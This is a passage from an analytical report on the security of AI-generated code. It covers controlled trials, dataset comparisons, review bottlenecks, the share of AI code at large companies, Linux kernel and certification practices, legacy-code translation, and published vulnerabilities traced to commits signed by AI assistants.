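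The participants in all these trials used completion or chat tools, and none handed a whole project to an agent. Research on agents often leaves out the programmer. In *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026), two agents built 400 complete web applications from 100 written specifications, half of them with security instructions, and there was no human control group. The paper points out that an agent's choices about logins and input checks often go into the finished application without anyone reading the relevant lines. The trials with Copilot and Gemini may therefore be a poor guide to agents, since a person who accepts a whole application has fewer chances to notice a flaw than one who accepts a few lines at a time.

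### Human and AI versions of the same code

Another approach is to give a model a task that a person has already done and compare the results. Asare, Nagappan and Asokan (2022), in *Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?*, took 153 known vulnerabilities from real C and C++ projects. For each, they deleted the faulty lines and everything after them in the file, then let Copilot continue. Copilot reproduced the original vulnerability in 51 cases (33%) and wrote the programmers' eventual fix in 39 (25%). In the other 63 it wrote something else, which the researchers did not check for other flaws.

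One of the deleted passages came from code for short-range wireless communication. The function had to confirm that a request named both a device and a target before using either. The original programmer had checked only for the device, but Copilot checked for both. However, when the original vulnerability was a general failure to validate input, Copilot's version sometimes matched the flaw but never the fix.

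Asare and colleagues concluded that Copilot is not as bad as human developers at introducing vulnerabilities. Their study can't support this conclusion because, as in SusVibes, every case was one where a person had already written vulnerable code. A fair comparison would also include cases where the person wrote secure code, to see how often Copilot added a flaw. Copilot may also have seen some of the fixes in training. It wrote the fix for 16% of the vulnerabilities published in 2017 and 41% of those from 2019. Asare and others later ran a small trial with 25 students and professionals, which Jost and colleagues summarize. Access to Copilot was associated with more secure solutions on the harder of two C tasks but made no difference on the easier one.

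*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, September 2026) reports a much larger comparison that doesn't start from human failures. Its dataset contains 787,562 human-written functions from more than 34,000 public projects, together with the short descriptions that programmers had written for them. The researchers gave each description to three models and ran the same security scanner over the human and AI versions. The table shows the share of functions with at least one security warning.

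| Author of the code | Python | Java | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human programmers | 5.6% | 3.0% | 8.9% |
| OpenAI models | 8.0% | 8.2% | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 8.0% | 19.6% | 9.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 5.7% | 6.1% | 6.7% |

In Python and Java, people did better than every model. The OpenAI model's Python code had 13,419 warnings about commands that a user could tamper with, against 2,243 in the human code. DeepSeek-Coder's poor result in Java came largely from debugging code left in place and private information written to log files. The results for C, which a 2025 version of the study did not cover, were more mixed. Human C code had 13,565 high-severity warnings, more than any model's code, and most of them concerned writing past the end of a reserved block of memory. The models made that mistake less often but more often wrote code that checks a file and then uses it a moment later, which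 gives an attacker time to swap the file.

These aren't quite comparisons of the same function, though. The AI versions were about half as long, which Improta and colleagues attribute partly to missing error handling and input checks. A scanner can't flag a risky operation that the model left out. It also can't analyse code that doesn't parse, so Qwen's score looks better than it should because 16% of its C answers were empty or invalid. The human code may have had an advantage too, because it came from published projects where other people could have reviewed and repaired it, while the AI code was a first draft.

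Most of the models are also old. The researchers did run Claude Opus 4.8 on 600 tasks, and the scanner raised security warnings on roughly a third. But they had chosen tasks prone to problems, so that share can't be compared with the percentages in the table.

### Flaws per line and total flaws

These studies mainly report rates, either the share of insecure answers or the number of flaws per line or function. The number of flaws that reach users also depends on how much code people write. If a team using an assistant produces three times as much code at the same flaw rate, it produces three times as many flaws. The rate would have to fall by two-thirds to keep the total unchanged.

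The shopping-list trial contains a real case. Sandoval and colleagues counted the severe flaws in every function that compiled:

| Group | Functions that compiled | Severe flaws per function | Severe flaws in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without assistant | 139 | 2.09 | 290 |
| With assistant | 204 | 2.21 | 451 |

The rate was only 6% higher with the assistant, but the total was 56% higher, almost entirely because the assisted students got 47% more functions to compile. Similarly, in the Gmail task, all the programs in both groups were insecure, but Copilot doubled the number that worked from 10 to 20. Programs that don't work are unlikely to be used, so the number of insecure programs that someone might run also doubled.

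Estimates of how much faster people work with assistants vary. *Specification-Driven Development as the Foundation of AI-Native Enterprise Software Engineering* (Alenezi, 2026) cites an experiment with 151 participants, almost all professionals, in which AI cut the median time to build a feature by 30.7%. A team that used all the saved time to build similar features would build about 44% more of them, and would need 31% fewer flaws per feature to keep the total number of flaws from rising. None of the trials found a statistically clear overall improvement in security that large, although the paid version of Gemini halved the rate of insecure password storage.

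A larger total number of errors isn't automatically a worse outcome, because the extra code also has benefits. The assisted students' additional functions did something useful, and a company may prefer 20 insecure programs it can repair to 10 such programs and 10 that don't run. But a finding of "no difference in the rate" is reassuring about the number of model errors in use only if output stays the same.

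Rates per line can also mislead when one version is shorter. Suppose a person and a model write the same feature with one flaw each, the person in 100 lines and the model in 50. The model's code has twice as many flaws per line, but users of either version face one flaw. In the study by Improta and colleagues, the models' C functions had between 14% and 36% fewer warnings in total than the human ones, but more per line because they were about half as long. The right measure depends on whether the extra lines in the human code do anything that users need. If somebody has to add error handling to the model's code later, the added lines will have flaws of their own.

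### Automation bias and the limits of review

People who work with automated systems tend to accept the output without checking it carefully enough. Psychologists call this automation bias. In programming, it would mean accepting suggested code with a flaw that the programmer would have caught or avoided when working alone.

Sandoval and colleagues traced one flaw through their recordings. To add an item to the shopping list, a function has to store the item's name, and the safe way to do this is to copy the text. Storing only the address of the original is easier, but if another part of the program later releases that memory, the list points to whatever is stored there next. The flaw first appeared in a suggestion for 17 of 24 assisted students who made this mistake. Once it was in a student's file, the assistant tended to suggest it again. One student received 20 suggestions containing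 the flaw and accepted 10, and five copies remained in the finished program.

Across all types of flaw, however, the students' own code had about as many flaws per line as the suggestions they accepted without editing. They wrote 60% of the lines themselves, and those lines contained 63% of the flaws. Unedited suggestions made up 16% of the lines and contained 16% of the flaws.

The trust ratings in the Stanford trial are consistent with automation bias but don't prove it. Participants who knew less about security may have trusted the assistant more and also written worse code, without the trust causing the worse code. In the study by Jost and colleagues, one Gemini user said they did not know enough about security to tell whether the code was insecure. Developers working without an assistant can be overconfident too. In the trial by Mousavi and colleagues, where every program was insecure,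 only three developers disagreed that their Copilot-assisted program was secure and only eight disagreed that the program they had written alone was secure, a difference that could be due to chance.

Checking by a second person becomes more important if the first one checks less, and assistants put pressure on that stage too. Writing code gets faster with an assistant, but reading it carefully takes about as long as before. Suppose that a team's reviewers can read 100 changes a week, that one change in ten has a serious flaw, and that reviewers catch 60% of the flaws in what they read. The last figure is close to the share of participants who found the vulnerability in the review experiment by Braz and colleagues, after a hint. If the team then triples its output and merges whatever the reviewers can't get to, the numbers change like this:

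| Per week (invented figures) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes written | 100 | 300 |
| Changes with a flaw | 10 | 30 |
| Changes reviewed | 100 | 100 |
| Flaws caught | 6 | 6 |
| Flaws merged | 4 | 24 |

When output triples, six times as many flaws get through, even though the assistant's code is exactly as good as the team's own. The same thing happens more gradually if reviewers skim to keep up. Automated scanners and AI reviewers can reduce the effect because their capacity grows with the amount of code, provided they find the kinds of flaws the human reviewers would have found. A team can also refuse to merge code that nobody has read. It then still merges four flaws a week, but its output stays at 100 changes until it finds more reviewers.

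## How much new code AI writes and how much enters infrastructure software

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous fall and 25% in 2024 (Semafor, *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated*, 2026). The figure covers code that engineers have approved (Kanchwala, *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated*, 2026). Other companies have published similar figures, but they count different things, and none of the figures covers infrastructure software separately.

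### What the percentages count

Pichai didn't say whether he was counting lines, characters or changes, and the choice can change the figure a lot. Suppose a programmer makes four commits in a week. An assistant writes all 300 lines of the first, 20 of the 100 lines in each of the next two, and none of the 100 lines in the last. AI wrote 57% of the lines, contributed to 75% of the commits and wrote 25% of the commits entirely.

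Google's figures have differed in this way. In June 2024, two of its engineers, Satish Chandra and Maxim Tabachnyk, wrote that code completion supplied about half of the characters in new code. They counted the characters programmers accepted from suggestions as a share of all characters accepted or typed. Four months later, Pichai put AI's share of new code at just over a quarter.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) described AI research at the company as partly automated, with people still involved. According to Decrypt's article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, AI wrote most of Google's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Both can be true because an engineer can plan a change, correct the agent and approve the result without typing any of the code. People had the fewest chances to catch a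 model's mistakes in the remaining changes, roughly 12%, but the percentage doesn't show whether these were spelling corrections or changes to a storage system.

Meta's target for 2026 is for 65% of its engineers to use AI for more than 75% of the code they commit. If every engineer committed the same amount and the other 35% used no AI, Meta could reach that target with AI involved in about half of its code. Snap, by contrast, has reported that AI generates 65% of its new code.

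Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* instead reports output per person. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers contributed eight times as many lines of code a day as before. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines measure quantity and not quality. However, the total number of flaws still depends partly on how much code is written.

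Surveys cover more companies but rely on respondents' estimates. Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, surveyed 1,149 technology professionals. On average, they estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). "Significantly assisted" could include code that a person wrote after asking a chatbot for advice. *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (Cross, 2026) reports that JetBrains, which makes programming tools, got 47% in its 2026 survey.

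Estimates for GitHub vary even more. In February 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis attributed about 4% of public commits to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. *Who Is Using AI to Code?*, by Simone Daniotti, Johannes Wachs and colleagues, estimated that AI wrote about 30% of the Python functions that US programmers were adding at the end of 2024, based on a program trained to recognize AI-written Python. The SemiAnalysis figure is lower partly because it counts only commits that carry Claude Code's signature, which leaves out other tools and unlabelled AI-written code.

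Google's figure is the most relevant to infrastructure software because the company runs one of the largest clouds, and its new code includes the systems that control that cloud. It is less clear how much protection the engineers' approval gives. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used records of 300 million work events at 718 firms to compare firms that adopted coding assistants and agents at different times. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision, so they didn't simply approve the extra code. Review became a bottleneck, and output rose by less than the gain in coding productivity. The increase in revisions could mean that reviewers were more careful or that the code was worse, and it is unknown how many flaws they missed.

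### AI Code in the Wild

A company can count the code its own assistants produce, but outsiders studying public projects must rely on labels that programmers leave or infer from the code itself whether a model wrote it. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried to infer this from the code in *AI Code in the Wild*. They collected every file that changed in GitHub's 1,000 most popular repositories between January 2022 and mid-2025, along with more than 7,000 code changes linked to CVE entries, each with the vulnerable code and its repair.

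The detector combines five existing programs, all built to recognize AI-written prose. Each program scores how likely it is that AI wrote a file. The most cautious program checks each file first, and if its score is above 0.9, the detector labels the file AI-written. Otherwise the detector averages all five scores, counting the cautious program's score twice, and labels the file AI-written if the average is at least 0.53. For example, if the cautious program gives 0.6 and the others give 0.7, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, the average is 0.55 and the file is labeled AI-written.

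Wang and colleagues tested the detector on about 40,000 files written by people and about as many written by 11 models. They took the human files from 2008 to 2010 to be certain that people had written them. The detector labelled 71.8% of the test files correctly, while random guessing would get 50%. It caught 72.2% of the AI files, and 71.6% of the files it flagged were AI-written. Because the test set was evenly split, those two figures imply that it also flagged about 29% of the human files.

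This error rate is large enough to undermine the main results. If the detector performed as it did in the test, it would flag 29% of the files in a project with no AI-written code. If the true share of AI-written files is *p*, it would flag 0.722*p* + 0.286(1 − *p*) of the files. Solving that for *p* gives the last column below.

| Type of file | Share flagged as AI-written | Share implied by the test's error rates |
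|---|---|---|
| TypeScript | 45.4% | 39% |
| Documentation | 38.6% | 23% |
| Core logic | 34.5% | 13% |
| C | 27.3% | below zero |
| Java | 25.4% | below zero |
| Tests | 22.3% | below zero |
| Configuration and data | 9.7% | below zero |

A share can't be negative, so the detector's error rate must vary between types of file. It must also vary between projects, because the detector flagged only about 4% of files in the ten repositories with the lowest shares. The last column is therefore no better an estimate than the middle one. The ranking is doubtful too, because TypeScript comes first and nobody knows how often the detector misclassifies human-written TypeScript as AI-generated. The language did not exist until 2012, so the human half of the test set can't have contained any.

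The results over time support the same conclusion. By the paper's count, AI's contribution was between 60% and 68% throughout 2022, even though GitHub opened Copilot to the general public only in June of that year and ChatGPT came out in November. The detector also attributed to AI around a quarter of the vulnerabilities at the start of 2022. Most of that code must have been older than any popular coding assistant, and a quarter is close to what false alarms alone would produce.

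Wang and colleagues found the highest share of AI-written code in documentation, followed by core logic, and the lowest in configuration. By their count, people wrote most of the code in every type of file. The paper's abstract places AI-written code mainly in documentation, tests, refactoring and the "glue" that connects components, with core logic and security-critical configuration mostly left to people. The low share in configuration fits that description, but core logic has a higher share than tests.

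The comparison by project size is more relevant to infrastructure software, which is often kept in large, old repositories. The ten projects with the highest AI shares averaged about 2,700 files each. The ten with the lowest averaged about 15,400, of which the detector attributed an average of 640 to AI. If those labels are right, a large project with a low AI share can still contain a lot of AI-written code.

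In the vulnerability data, the detector attributed more than three quarters of the flaws to people. AI's share of the flaws was larger than its share of the repairs in every language, by 7.6 percentage points in C#, 2.5 in C and 0.4 in Rust. But elsewhere in the paper, Wang and colleagues say that AI's share of the repairs was consistently larger than its share of the flaws in 2022 and for most of 2023. They don't reconcile the two results, so we can't tell from the paper whether AI fixed more flaws than it introduced.

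The flaws attributed to AI were about as severe as the human ones, with a median of 7.0 against 7.1 on the standard ten-point scale. Attackers could reach 86.8% of the AI flaws over a network, compared with 80.8% of the human flaws. Wang and colleagues conclude that AI-written flaws are more exposed, but the difference could also come from detector errors. In their test set, 56% of the AI files were web and application code, against 26% of the human files, so a detector that tended to mislabel web code as AI-written would score well on the test and produce the same difference. The test set had only 166 AI-written files from platforms and operating systems, so the detector's reliability on such software is close to unknown.

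### The Linux kernel

For infrastructure software, programmers' own records are more useful than a detector. The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most cloud servers and all Android phones, has a public history of every commit. Each release contains well over 10,000 changes from around 2,000 people.

At a conference in June 2025, Sasha Levin, who helps maintain the Linux kernel's long-lived stable versions, showed a patch under his name that had gone into version 6.15. A model had written all of it, including the description, and Levin had reviewed and tested it, Jonathan Corbet reported for LWN, a Linux news site. The patch replaced a hand-built lookup table in the kernel's tracing code, which records what the system is doing, with the kernel's standard one.

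Steven Rostedt, the maintainer who had accepted the patch, learned only later that a model had written it. He then found a small mistake. The original table had a marker that placed it in memory with other data that programs read often and rarely change, which helps the processor's cache. The new version lacked this marker. The kernel still gave correct results, though perhaps very slightly more slowly. Rostedt said he would have examined the patch more thoroughly if he had known that a model wrote it.

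The defect is mild, and a person doing the same tidying could have dropped the marker too. But the author, who knew that the code was AI-written, and a maintainer who has worked on the tracing code for many years both missed it in a short patch. The error was an omission, like the missing checks that reviewers and functional tests overlook in the laboratory studies.

Levin has also used models to help choose which fixes to copy from the newest kernel into the stable ones, which most devices run. People wrote those fixes, so AI assisted with the changes but did not write the code. The risk is also different, because a correct fix can break an older kernel that lacks another change the fix relies on.

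The kernel's documentation now has rules for coding assistants. A contributor who used one should add an "Assisted-by" line to the commit, naming the tool and the model version. Only a person may add the "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies the contributor's right to submit the code under the kernel's license. That person must review the AI-written code and take full responsibility for it. Maintainers add their own sign-off as they pass the patch upward, so the record shows which people handled it.

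Nobody can enforce the disclosure rule against a contributor who doesn't mention using AI. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still leads its development, made this point in January 2026. He argued against using the documentation to fight low-quality AI submissions because the people who send them won't label them. The sign-off identifies someone to ask when a patch goes wrong, but it can't show how carefully that person read the code.

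The labels could eventually help researchers measure how often AI-assisted commits introduce bugs, which the detector can't do. When kernel developers fix a bug, they usually add a "Fixes" line naming the commit that introduced it. A researcher could count how many "Assisted-by" commits are later named in "Fixes" lines, and compare them with unlabelled commits of similar size in the same part of the kernel. Unlabelled AI-written code would make the comparison less accurate, and researchers would have to wait for the bugs to be found. Jenny Guanni Qu of the investment firm Pebblebed analysed the kernel's "Fixes" lines in January 2026 and found that bugs stayed hidden for about two years on average. Many mistakes in patches from 2026 would not be known until 2028 or later.

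AI-written code also reaches widely used projects as repairs. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that in six months its CodeMender agent had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects, the largest of which had 4.5 million lines of code.

### Projects that refuse AI-written code

Some infrastructure projects have banned AI-written code. In April 2024, Gentoo, a version of Linux whose users mostly build software from source code, forbade contributions made with the help of AI language tools. NetBSD, a Unix-like operating system, followed in May 2024. QEMU, a program that lets one computer imitate another and that many cloud systems use to run virtual machines, did the same in June 2025.

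| Project | Rule as adopted | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Gentoo (2024) | No content created with AI language tools | The council may reconsider if a tool overcomes its objections |
| NetBSD (2024) | Treats AI-written code as having doubtful legal origins | Written approval from the project's core team |
| QEMU (2025) | Declines contributions believed to contain AI-written content | Case-by-case requests |

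Model errors were only one of the reasons these projects restricted AI-written code. Gentoo's council cited quality, copyright and ethics. QEMU objected on legal grounds, because contributors have to certify that they may submit their code under its license, and its maintainers doubted that anyone could do so for a model's output. NetBSD put AI-written code in the same category as code copied from a source with an unsuitable license. If courts settled the copyright question, the legal objection would no longer apply, but model errors such as a missing bounds check would be just as dangerous.

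The bans were also open to revision from the start. In September 2025, Paolo Bonzini, a longtime QEMU developer, proposed an exception for mechanical changes that involve no creative choice, such as renaming something throughout the code. His proposal would have eased the copyright problem, but mechanical changes can still be harmful, as the lost marker in the kernel's tracing code shows.

A project's ban on AI-written code covers contributions to the project but not its dependencies. Gentoo's policy explicitly allows packages of software whose own developers use AI. Gentoo therefore distributes the Linux kernel, including any AI-written patches in it, but refuses an AI-written installation script for it. QEMU commonly runs on Linux and relies on the kernel for much of its speed. To avoid all AI-written code, a project would have to freeze its dependencies at old versions and give up their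 security fixes, which would probably be more dangerous than using the AI-written code.

Enforcement here also depends on contributors' honesty. A maintainer may recognize a clumsy AI-written patch, but a good one looks like a patch written by a person. A project that used a detector like the one in *AI Code in the Wild* would wrongly accuse many of its human contributors.

### Certified software in aircraft and cars

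Aircraft software has to pass much stricter checks. Regulators in the United States and Europe accept the DO-178C standard as a way to show that airborne software is fit for use. It assigns each piece of software a level according to what would happen if it failed, from A (a crash) to E (no effect on safety). Level A has 71 objectives, level D has 26 and level E has none. For 30 of the level A objectives, someone other than the author has to check the work.

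Engineers start from written requirements and break them down until each is precise enough to code. They then link every requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check it. They derive the tests from the requirements rather than from the code, then measure which code the tests exercised. Code that no test reached may be something nobody asked for, and the team has to explain it or remove it.

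At level A, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose that the software may deploy a braking device only if the wheels are on the ground and either the speed is low or the pilot has pressed an override. Four tests are enough:

| Wheels on ground | Speed low | Override | Deploys |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | yes |
| no | yes | no | no |
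| yes | no | no | no |
| yes | no | yes | yes |

The first two rows differ only in the wheels, the first and third only in the speed, and the last two only in the override. If a model had written "and" instead of "or", the first test would fail. But these measurements would not reveal a check that is missing from both the requirements and the code. People have to notice that it is missing when they review the requirements.

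DO-178C dates from 2011 and does not prohibit AI-written code. But if a team relies on a tool's output without checking it, the team must first qualify the tool, which means producing evidence that the tool is dependable. Manufacturers have done this for conventional code generators such as SCADE, which turns diagrams of control systems into C. SCADE's makers can specify exactly what code each diagram should produce and test that it does. A language model has no such specification, and the same request may produce different code the next time, so qualifying one looks impractical. A manufacturer can still use a coding assistant if it verifies all of the output as though a person had written it. That removes much of the time saved, since verification in such projects usually takes more work than writing the code.

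The car industry's standard, ISO 26262, works similarly. It grades hazards from A to D, with D the most serious, and has teams rate each software tool on whether a fault in it could put an error into the car and how likely they are to detect that error. A team that thoroughly reviews and tests an assistant's code can argue that it would catch most errors and so needs little evidence about the assistant. That argument depends on the quality of the review, and the trials with programmers, in which people were often confident about insecure code, are a reason to ask for proof that the review works. Car makers in the United States certify their own compliance with federal safety rules, which don't require ISO 26262, so an outside assessor may never see the code.

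Public records don't show whether AI-written code has already passed either process. Aircraft manufacturers submit their software plans to the regulator, and these normally stay confidential. The regulator approves the finished system, and there is no public list of which tools wrote which lines. Passing also wouldn't prove that the code is safe. The software that repeatedly pushed down the noses of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft before they crashed in 2018 and 2019 largely did what its designers had specified, including acting on a single faulty sensor. Certification is good at finding code that departs from its requirements, but a mistake that a model makes while helping to write the requirements could pass through every later step.

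### Translating old COBOL and C

AI-written code enters infrastructure software gradually through new features, but using AI to translate an old program into a newer language can replace a whole system at once. Banks, insurers and governments still manage core records with programs written in COBOL, a business language from 1959 that few young programmers learn. IBM announced an AI tool for turning mainframe COBOL into Java in 2023. In March 2025, Wired reported that officials wanted to move the US Social Security Administration, which had more than 60 million lines of COBOL, off the language within months, probably with the help of AI.

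Old programs are hard to translate because they depend on language behavior that nobody wrote down. For example, monthly interest of 0.19% on a balance of $1,234.50 comes to $2.34555. When a COBOL program stores that amount in a field with two decimal places, it drops the extra digits and records $2.34, unless the programmer asked for rounding. A Java translation that rounds to the nearest cent records $2.35. Across two million accounts, roughly half would gain a cent, or about $10,000 a month in total. The Java code would look correct to a reviewer who didn't know the COBOL rule.

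Field sizes cause a similar problem. A five-digit COBOL field that receives 100,000 keeps only the last five digits and stores zero. A Java program would normally store 100,000. The Java result is better, but a program that uses it later may have been compensating for the zero for thirty years.

Teams that translate a program have one advantage over teams that add new features, because they can still run the old version. They can feed both versions the same recorded transactions and compare every result. This would expose the rounding error on the first day, but it tests only the situations in the recording. If the team replays transactions from March, the routines for the end of the tax year never run, and an error there goes unnoticed until December. The comparison also treats the old program as correct, so it misses any mistakes that the translation copies.

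The usual aim of translating C code is to remove memory errors. In 2024, DARPA, the US military's research agency, launched a program called TRACTOR to automate the translation of C into Rust, a newer language that prevents most of these errors. Ordinary Rust guards against the kind of out-of-bounds write that Copilot produced in the 2021 experiment. It reserves as much memory as the text needs when converting a number to text, and it stops the program if the code tries to write past the end of a block of memory, so neighbouring data isn't overwritten. The translated program could therefore be safer overall even if a model makes more logical mistakes than a careful person would. But Rust lets programmers switch off some of these protections in sections marked "unsafe", and a model that copies the structure of the C code too closely may need many such sections. Rust also doesn't prevent logical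 mistakes such as a missing login check or a wrong rounding rule.

In December 2025, Galen Hunt, a senior engineer at Microsoft, advertised a job on a team whose goal was to use AI to help eliminate all of the company's C and C++ code by 2030. His target was one million lines of code per engineer per month. At that pace, an engineer working eight hours a day would have to approve about 100 lines a minute. Nobody can review code that fast, so nearly all the checking would have to be automatic. Hunt later explained that this was a research project and that Microsoft was not rewriting Windows in Rust with AI.

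## Published vulnerabilities traced to AI-written code

When a public project fixes a vulnerability, researchers can search its history for the commit that introduced the flaw, and sometimes that commit carries a coding assistant's signature. The Systems Software & Security Lab (SSLab) at the Georgia Institute of Technology has run such searches since May 2025. Its public dashboard, *Vibe Security Radar*, lists 78 vulnerabilities that the lab traced to AI-written code between May 1, 2025 and March 24, 2026. Unlike the errors in the laboratory tests, these are published flaws in real products, but the lab can count a flaw only if the commit still carries the assistant's signature.

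### Tracing a flaw to the commit that introduced it

The lab starts from security advisories, the public notices that describe a vulnerability and the versions it affects. One of them concerns OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own computers and control through chat apps. The owner can restrict OpenClaw to a list of approved users. In two versions from February 2026, the plugin for one of these apps, Synology Chat, handled an empty list wrongly. An owner who switched the restriction on but had not yet listed anyone would expect the agent to obey nobody, but it obeyed everybody on the app. This invented Python version has the same error:

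```
if allowed_users and sender not in allowed_users:
    reject(message)
```

Python treats an empty list as false, so when `allowed_users` is empty, the condition is false and the program rejects no one. Deleting `allowed_users and` fixes the bug.

The methodology page of the Vibe Security Radar describes the next steps. The lab's software looks for the commit that fixed the flaw by following links in the advisory or, if that fails, searching GitHub for the vulnerability's number. It compares the files before and after the fix, which in this example picks out the `if` line. It then uses the blame command in Git, the system that most projects use to record changes, to find the commit that last changed that line. The software checks that commit for traces of 40 coding assistants, such as a "Co-authored-by" line in the description or a bot's email address. The lab then uses a language model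 to identify the vulnerability from the fix and judge whether the suspect commit caused it, and drops the case if the model finds no connection.

Blame can point to the wrong commit, such as one in which an assistant only re-indented a faulty line that a person wrote. The language model is supposed to catch such cases, but the methodology page gives no error rate for its verdicts, and the dashboard carries a warning that its results may contain errors. The search can also miss flaws. The fix for a missing login check may only add lines, which leaves no old line to blame, so the software has to work from the surrounding code. Missing checks were a common model error in the laboratory tests.

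A signature shows that an assistant took part in a commit, but not that it wrote the faulty line. The programmer may have written that line or asked for the behavior that turned out to be unsafe.

### The 78 cases

Georgia Tech's April 2026 statement, *Bad Vibes*, reports that the lab found about 18 cases in the last seven months of 2025 and 56 in the first three months of 2026 (6 in January, 15 in February and 35 in March). In August 2025 the lab had linked two vulnerabilities to Claude Code.

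Of the first 74 cases, 14 were critical and 25 high on the standard severity scale. By March 24, the total had reached 78, of which 43 were critical or high. These include command injection, login bypasses, and server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server send requests to addresses the attacker chooses.

Part of the increase comes from one project. OpenClaw accounts for around 20 of the 74 cases, and for five of the ten most recent entries on the dashboard. The other five entries come from five different projects:

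| Project | Flaw | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Anchorr, a bot for the chat service Discord | Ordinary Discord users can steal all the passwords and keys it stores | Critical |
| qui, a web interface for a file-sharing program | It trusts requests that come from any other website | Critical |
| MyTube, a personal video library | A stranger can become an administrator | High |
| PDFME, a library for making PDF files | A small file expands until the program runs out of memory | Medium |
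| wolfSSL, an encryption library for small devices | Tampering with the chip can expose keys | Medium |

Only wolfSSL is clearly infrastructure software. Manufacturers build it into devices that need encrypted connections, and the devices' users may not know it is there. The flaw is in the code that runs two of the new encryption standards designed to withstand quantum computers on a family of small processors. An attacker who can physically disturb the processor at the right moment, for example with a voltage spike, can corrupt the random-looking data from which the program derives its keys. The commit that introduced the flaw carried the signature of Devin, an autonomous agent.

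This case shows that AI-written code has reached a cryptographic library that other products depend on. It is weaker evidence of a serious model error, because the attacker needs physical access to the device and the code can be correct in ordinary use while lacking protection against this kind of tampering.

The severity scale measures how much an attacker could do to an affected system, not how many systems are affected. A critical flaw in Anchorr endangers the people who run that bot, while a medium one in wolfSSL could be in far more places, though only in products that use the new standards on those processors. Hanqing Zhao, the project's founder, said the vulnerabilities lead to breaches, but Georgia Tech's statement doesn't include an example.

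The dashboard's count stops just before the search for vulnerabilities changed. Epoch AI, a research group, counted around 2,500 high- and critical-severity CVEs from notable organizations in July 2026, about five times the monthly record before April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability. *Agents on the Patch Path* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026) reports the same surge among the advisories that GitHub's staff review. GitHub's database had 10,492 of these advisories from 2026 by September 23, compared with fewer than 3,700 in each of the previous three years. A higher count of AI-caused flaws after March could therefore reflect more searching as well as more flawed code.

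OpenClaw had 629 reviewed advisories by September. If Zhao is right that its developers relied heavily on AI, this project alone may contain more AI-written vulnerabilities than the dashboard lists for all projects.

### AI's share of the flaws and of the commits

The lab found its 78 cases by scanning 46,831 advisories. It can trace a flaw only if the flaw has a known fix, which was true for 24% of the advisories, or about 11,240. The 78 cases are 0.7% of those.

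AI's share of commits is larger than its share of published vulnerabilities. Claude Code alone had signed about 4% of public commits by February 2026. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) searched more than 180 million repositories for traces of AI. In projects with at least one commit attributed to AI, AI's share of commits rose from 1.6% in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026. At face value, these figures suggest that AI-written code causes far fewer vulnerabilities per commit than human code.

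Zhao does not find this credible. In The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, he attributed the low count to blind spots in detection and called it a lower bound, not a ratio. Hidden AI use certainly lowers the count, but it also lowers AI's measured share of commits, because both figures rely on signatures. If programmers removed half of all signatures at random, the lab would find half as many cases, a census would find half as many AI commits, and the comparison would not change. Hidden use distorts the comparison only if signatures disappear more often from flawed code than from other code. OpenClaw may be an example, since its developers removed most traces of AI and it has hundreds of advisories.

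The delay before discovery could explain much more of the gap. An advisory published in March 2026 may concern code written in 2019. Bugs in the Linux kernel stay hidden for about two years on average, and Claude Code did not exist two years before the dashboard's count ended. The invented figures below illustrate the effect of this delay, assuming AI-written code is exactly as flawed as human code.

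| When programmers added the flawed code | Share of this month's advisories | AI's share of code added then | Advisories due to AI-written code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the last 3 months | 10% | 5% | 0.50% |
| 3 to 12 months ago | 25% | 1% | 0.25% |
| More than a year ago | 65% | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | 0.75% |

In this example, AI writes 5% of the newest code but accounts for only 0.75% of the advisories. That share is close to the lab's 0.7%, but the match doesn't show that AI and human code are equally safe, because small changes to the invented figures would halve or double the 0.75%.

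The delay also means that the lab's count can so far include only AI-written flaws that came to light within months, such as the one in OpenClaw's Synology plugin. Flaws in old, quiet libraries may take years to appear in any such list, because those libraries attract less attention than a popular new agent.

In Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, Zhao estimated that the true number of cases was 5 to 10 times what the lab could detect, or roughly 400 to 700. That would be 3.6% to 6.2% of the traceable advisories. He based the estimate on projects like OpenClaw, where the lab could confirm about 20 cases at a time when the project had more than 300 advisories. If AI had caused all 300, the lab would have been detecting one in 15 of OpenClaw's cases. But OpenClaw is unusual in how much AI its developers used and how many of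 the traces they removed, so it is a poor basis for estimating the number of cases in other open-source software.

Comparing AI and human commits within the same projects avoids some of these problems. For each commit in which a person fixed a bug, Khosravani and Mockus checked whether AI had made the previous change to the same file. In projects that used Claude Code, this happened a third as often as expected from AI's share of commits. Developers reversed 1.1% of Claude Code's commits, compared with 1.6% of human ones. They reversed commits by another agent, OpenHands, more often than human ones.

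These results are mildly favorable to AI-written code, but the previous change to a file is often not the one that caused the bug. The test also leaves out bugs that an assistant fixed, which could be a large omission because 55% of Claude Code's commits in those projects mentioned fixing something in their descriptions. And the researchers counted bugs of all kinds, few of which would be vulnerabilities.

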